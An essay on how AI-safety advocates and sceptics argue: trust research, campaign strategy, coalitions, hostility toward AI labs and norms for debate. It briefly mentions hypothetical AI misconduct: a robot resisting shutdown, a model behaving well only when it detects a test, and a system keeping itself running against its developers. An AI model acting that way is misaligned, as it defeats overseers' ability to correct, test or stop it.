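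Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) studied "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. In their experiments on negotiation, people who paltered tended to excuse themselves because they had said nothing false, while the people they misled felt deceived. Paltering in reply to a direct question seemed especially unethical. Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues (2006) studied whether trust recovers, using a repeated game in which players could pass money to a partner and hope to get some back. When a partner kept the money, players came to trust him again after he behaved well for several rounds. If he had also lied to them, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology.

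The participants were strangers playing for small sums, and voters may not care if they find out that a campaigner had a further reason. But safety advocates have written about extinction online for years, so a campaign that hid the subject would be easy to expose. Opponents are already looking for hidden motives, and The Dossier has called Humans First a front.

The dispute over SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to learn from a single campaign. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares, MIRI's president, recalls advising people involved in drafting the bill to be much more explicit about extinction. One of them concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI rules as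 slowing down an ordinary industry, and he thinks a bill looks "fishy" if it responds to a threat to everyone's life by requiring annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations. He also makes the bill sound weaker than it was, since it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state to sue them.

Soares has better evidence in the early reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Few of the famous people they didn't know responded. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. Politicians may therefore welcome a blunt warning in a private meeting but still find it too risky to repeat in public.

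Advocates can be candid without sharing MIRI's opinion. An advocate who puts the risk at 5% should say so, and would mislead people if she claimed MIRI's certainty because it sounded braver. Soares objects to the opposite fault, when people who think the danger is large say only that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. Many listeners have learned to distrust that kind of argument. He adds that plain speech can be polite, and that an advocate can tell a senator what she believes and offer to explain it later. One reader of his essay warns against treating a claim as obvious when the audience finds it strange. That reader tells people which claims are easier to accept, such as "AI is a huge deal", and which are harder, such as that an AI might want to take our things.

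In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares restates the book's thesis and then separately makes a weaker claim, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction. He says the weaker claim has become mainstream among AI researchers. Keeping the two claims apart helps readers, because they can reject the book's thesis and still take the weaker claim seriously.

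A blunt conclusion is not much use without a reason. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign about superintelligence, with a video intended for cinemas. A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that the video says superintelligence threatens everything we love but never defines it or explains why it would kill anyone. Most viewers already think extinction is bad, so appealing to that feeling teaches them nothing. Another user replied that plenty of people already know the idea and distrust AI companies. But even a short advertisement has room for one reason, for example that nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers.

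Nearer harms may also make people more receptive to warnings about extinction. Fortune (2026) points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue, so his warning had to persuade people on its merits. When Jacob Coxon resigned, many Americans were already angry about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also says that the public had been souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the fact, and AI had also become far more capable by the time Coxon resigned.

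There is a moral objection to using that anger. *A Coalition For The Future*, an essay about an AI conference, raises the concern that people will exploit harms to children and produce policies that take advantage of grief but solve nothing. An advocate who tells the story of a teenager's suicide should therefore support measures that might have protected him, even if they have no effect on superintelligence.

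### Allies who disagree about extinction

In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the people warning of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that their warnings make it harder to keep AI safe. In much of the debate after Coxon's resignation, people assumed that such warnings were either true or insincere.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by agreeing with safety advocates on several points, none of which depends on superintelligence. They agree that governments spend far too little on preventing rare disasters. A report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned in 2019 that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them.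 Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. They consider Dario Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents could take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying.

Hospitals, banks, security engineers, the ethics camp and safety advocates could form a coalition around these dangers, since all have reason to want better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, makes a similar case from a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. She expects coalitions to be easier to build if AI safety follows the example of aviation and medicine, because experts from many fields would see that their knowledge counts. Her review stopped in November 2023, though,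 and excluded forums and papers without peer review, where much of the writing on extinction appears. The number of papers on a danger also doesn't show how large the danger is.

The pandemic example can also support the opposite conclusion. The panels gave sober, well-supported warnings and named a modest price, and governments ignored them. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the summer's hacking by AI agents got a tiny fraction of the attention that Coxon later received. They blame a media environment that favours extinction over better-grounded dangers. An advocate could reply that she has to work in that environment, and that people listen to warnings about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they sympathise with this frustration but question whether more urgent warnings lead to better policy. Six weeks of hearings, investigations and a voluntary accord were too little evidence to tell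 whether they do.

Other advocates fear that a broad coalition would dilute their message. A bill might limit the training of the most advanced AI, protect children from chatbots and pay to retrain workers. If it is a few votes short, its sponsors will drop the part with the fewest supporters, which is probably the limit on training. MIRI expects most legislation against extinction to be "ground down into ineffective compromises" in this way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has excluded the public by design, and that its traditional advocates may have to give up some control of their story for the movement to grow.

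The safety movement is already something of a coalition. Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides it into people who think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, and people who don't want anyone to race. Members of both groups could sign the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction because it did not mention racing. This division shows a real disagreement, but it leaves out researchers who would prefer a worldwide agreement, work on safety in case there isn't one, and don't think a careful developer should stop while others continue.

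Opponents can cooperate while being clear about where they disagree. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and co-authors from the other side of the debate agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem. They also supported independent audits, openness from developers, and preventing AI from running critical systems by itself or improving itself unmonitored. They still disagree about a ban, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expect AI's main harms to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

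An alliance over audits can survive this disagreement if its members say openly why they want audits and what else they want. Then there is no hidden purpose to expose, and members can still campaign against each other on a ban. Allies who disagree may even help. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose support carries weight because the audience didn't expect it. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense but still wants independent audits may convince people MIRI could not.

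### Pressure and enmity

Advocates also disagree about how to treat the people who build AI. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that some campaigners make catastrophe more likely by persuading powerful groups that they are each other's enemies. People in conflict may still look for a deal, but enemies seldom do. Telling a colleague in private that two leaders hate each other does little harm, but telling one of them on social media that the other wants to destroy him may help make it true. The essay's public example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

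A simple example with invented numbers shows how distrust could do this kind of damage. Two AI companies each decide whether to slow down. If both do, each gains 10. A company that races gains 4 whatever the other does, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it gains 10p on average by slowing down, which is better than racing only if p is above 0.4. A quarrel that lowers its estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.3 would make it race, although both companies would be better off if they both slowed down.

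The case for public pressure assumes a different situation, in which a company gains 12 by racing while its rival slows down. Racing is then better whatever the rival does (12 against 10, or 4 against 0), so trust makes no difference. A fine or a loss of customers that reduced a racing company's payoff by 5 would make slowing down better in both cases (10 against 7, or 0 against −1). Hostility does harm if the first model is right, but if the second is right, companies will keep racing until someone penalizes racing heavily enough. In both models a company may refuse to slow down alone, so we can't tell which is right from the fact that none has stopped. Whether the companies accept binding limits that also apply to their rivals would be better evidence.

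Readers of the essay raised several objections. One was that hostility is often one-sided, and if a company already treats the public as an obstacle, telling people so is a useful warning. Another was that avoiding the subject of hostility can mislead, because some plans for AI assume that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can work together like ordinary business leaders, and anyone making such a plan needs to know how badly they get on. A third reader compared AI developers to a mad scientist who experiments on people without their consent, and argued that nobody should seek a mutually beneficial arrangement with such a person.

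The best reply to the third reader was that campaigners can call what someone is doing terrible, and try to stop it, without calling him a terrible person. If they call an engineer a murderer, he may decide that he has nothing to lose, and colleagues who might have changed his mind may conclude that talking is useless. The firebombing at Altman's home in April 2026 is another reason to direct blame at decisions and laws rather than at people.

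Nobody in that discussion offered data, but research on other movements helps a little. In a series of experiments, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2020) found that people supported a movement less when its protests were highly disruptive or harmful, such as blocking a motorway. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments on radical factions by Simpson and colleagues. Disruptive protest may therefore reduce support for the group that stages it while helping its more moderate allies.

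Protest groups also attract people they can't control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown over a threat purportedly made by an activist who was said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Organisations that work only through private meetings with officials seldom have to issue such statements.

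Pressure and cooperation can go together, as when a union strikes and negotiates in the same week. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes an October picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. The organiser, Dony Christie, chose the spot hoping that people from the labs could "just meet at a park in between them and work out a deal". One guest, Elliot Callender, had demonstrated outside OpenAI for more than a month and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely. Another, Skye Gunasekaran, worked on AI agents at a software company and thought better cybersecurity would help a lot. She also supported international cooperation to slow the race, and said there were plenty of reasons for it that didn't involve the end of the world.

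### Whether the movement's strategy has failed

Critics have faulted AI safety advocates for cooperating with AI companies in the past. Ben Landau-Taylor argues in a Palladium essay on the failed strategy of "AI doomers" that the movement helped start the race it now fears. Jaan Tallinn was an important early investor in DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Landau-Taylor also says that advocates want to slow AI down to gain time but mostly have no plan for using that time. He expects that if they convince the American government that AI is the key to the future, the government will develop it for military purposes.

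Many advocates replied that they would use the time for technical research, which accumulates from year to year even if governments get no wiser. Some doubt that even a century of such work would be enough, and would rather find ways to make people more intelligent so that future researchers have a better chance. Landau-Taylor takes that plan more seriously than the others. Other respondents pointed out that the movement has no headquarters that could adopt a single plan. Many policy groups work on safety research, openness or the groundwork for international agreements, which could be useful without a pause.

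One answer to the military objection is based on estimates that about $0.1 billion a year is spent on AI safety and about $200 billion on making AI more capable. An extra $10 billion would therefore multiply safety spending about a hundredfold but increase capabilities spending by only 5%. The figures are rough, and the argument depends on a worried government spending the money on safety, which Landau-Taylor doubts it would do.

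He is right that people who feared AI helped to fund companies that now build it. To know whether this made the danger worse, we would have to know who else would have funded DeepMind and OpenAI, and whether Google or another company would have moved as fast without them. By the autumn of 2026, legislators were asking about superintelligence and the heads of leading companies had called for a slowdown, which is more than the movement had achieved when he wrote. But no law yet limited how capable a system a company could build, and a hacking incident and one employee's resignation had caused much of the change. This history gives advocates who want to work with an AI company now a reason to ask what the company would have to do for them to leave.

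### What critics owe

A critic should answer the best version of a claim, preferably one its supporters would recognise. The AI Futures Project did this when it disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It said the strongest response was everything it had already written about the future of AI, but that it owed readers a more targeted reply. Its members had also debated Narayanan and Kapoor several times.

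Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more careful than its hostile title suggests. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI and have spent much of their careers separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic ones. It is fair of them to ask for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. They are less fair when they treat the alarming claims as claims about consciousness or free will, because Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching robot could resist being switched off without being conscious.

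Critics should also judge a speaker's claims separately from his motives. Prospect argues that the real answer to the warnings concerns their framing, not numbers or probabilities, because the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. The industry's influence is a good reason for journalists to find other experts, but readers can't learn from it whether a future system could escape human control.

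Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers accusations about AI companies' motives with evidence. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear to sell products. But Alexander goes too far when he calls all the stories about corporate motives "clearly false", since an executive can believe a warning and still use it to get favourable rules. The survey also can't show that the researchers are right, and those who worry most may have been more likely to respond.

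Everyone in the debate should disclose their financial interests, but disclosure alone is not enough. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not allow for this enough. A critic who mentions his shares in an AI company therefore still has to give reasons that readers can check.

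He should also say what would change his mind. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, likewise asks people who predict catastrophe to state their assumptions and say which observations would change the forecast. He also asks reporters to keep the word "could" when they repeat a warning like Coxon's, instead of turning it into a deadline.

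### Probabilities, and whether anyone owes a debate

Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, thought arguments about AI on Twitter had become contests over who belonged to the right tribe. He made a chart of questions and invited people to fill it in as a snapshot of their views. He hoped they would then discuss specific claims and probabilities instead of slogans.

A single probability of extinction can hide disagreement about the steps leading to it. Suppose Ann gives a 20% chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance that it would then wipe out humanity. Ben gives 90% and 11%. Both put the overall risk at about 10%, so they would look like allies on social media. If a company announced a working superintelligence tomorrow, Ann's estimate would jump to 50%, while Ben's would rise only to 11%. Ann has more reason to want it never built, while Ben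 is fairly confident that people could control it. Stating a probability for each step would show this difference. The numbers would still be guesses, and some people would do better to give a range, but a guess about a particular step is easier to question than one about the overall risk.

Nobody owes an opponent a debate in person. Alexander, who had challenged Pinker to one, agreed with him that such debates are a bad way to find the truth. His challenge drew many offers from podcasters and debating societies, who wanted an audience. A well-known person who accepted every challenge would have time for little else, and quicker speakers have an advantage on stage. But someone who tells a large audience that a group's fears are foolish, or that its work will kill everyone, owes that group an answer where the same audience can find it.

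Written exchanges make it easier to check sources. In September 2026 the news site Zeteo published Soares's essay and scheduled one for the next day by the technology critic Paris Marx, who is sceptical of the warnings. Readers get both views that way, but neither writer has to respond to the other. Kapoor and his opponents went further by debating each other and then writing down what they agreed on. People with power over AI owe the public more than writers do. Executives who ask for trust, and officials who want control of the technology, should have to answer questions from people they didn't choose.

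### Two hostile messages, rewritten

Both of the following messages are invented. The first is from a safety advocate:

> The ghouls who run the AI labs will murder your children for a bonus. Anyone who defends them is bought or stupid. Every decent person is on our side. Are you?

It contains a serious claim, that the companies are taking a risk with everyone's lives for commercial reasons. The rest tells readers what kind of people the two sides are. A version that keeps the claim might read:

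> If companies use today's methods to build AI more capable than people, I think it will probably kill everyone. Nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the goals we intend, and competition pushes each company to go ahead anyway. Governments should stop companies from building it until somebody can show how to control it. I'd be less worried if researchers could tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

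The second is from a sceptic:

> The doomers are a creepy Berkeley cult on a billionaire's payroll. They've been crying wolf for twenty years, and now they want to hand the future to China. Normal people are laughing at them.

Here the claims are that earlier warnings have not come true and that a pause would help China. Without the insults, the sceptic could write:

> People have warned for twenty years that AI will escape human control and destroy us, and it hasn't. The Hugging Face break-in was serious, but I think better security can prevent the next one. If America stops developing advanced AI and China doesn't, China will overtake us, so I oppose a pause. I'd reconsider if China accepted inspections, or if an AI system kept itself running for weeks while its developers tried to shut it down.

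In the rewritten statements, the advocate still says that everyone will probably die, and the sceptic still thinks the danger is exaggerated. The sceptic has dropped the remark about a billionaire's payroll. If he thinks the funding matters, he can name the donor and the group and say which of the group's statements he doubts as a result. Readers can now ask the advocate why today's methods would fail, and ask the sceptic how much we can learn about stronger systems from the behaviour of weaker ones.

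The hostile versions would probably spread further. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2021) analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American politicians and news organisations, and found that each additional word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of someone sharing a post by about 67%. But they didn't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind, and people who share insults about the other side have usually picked a side already.
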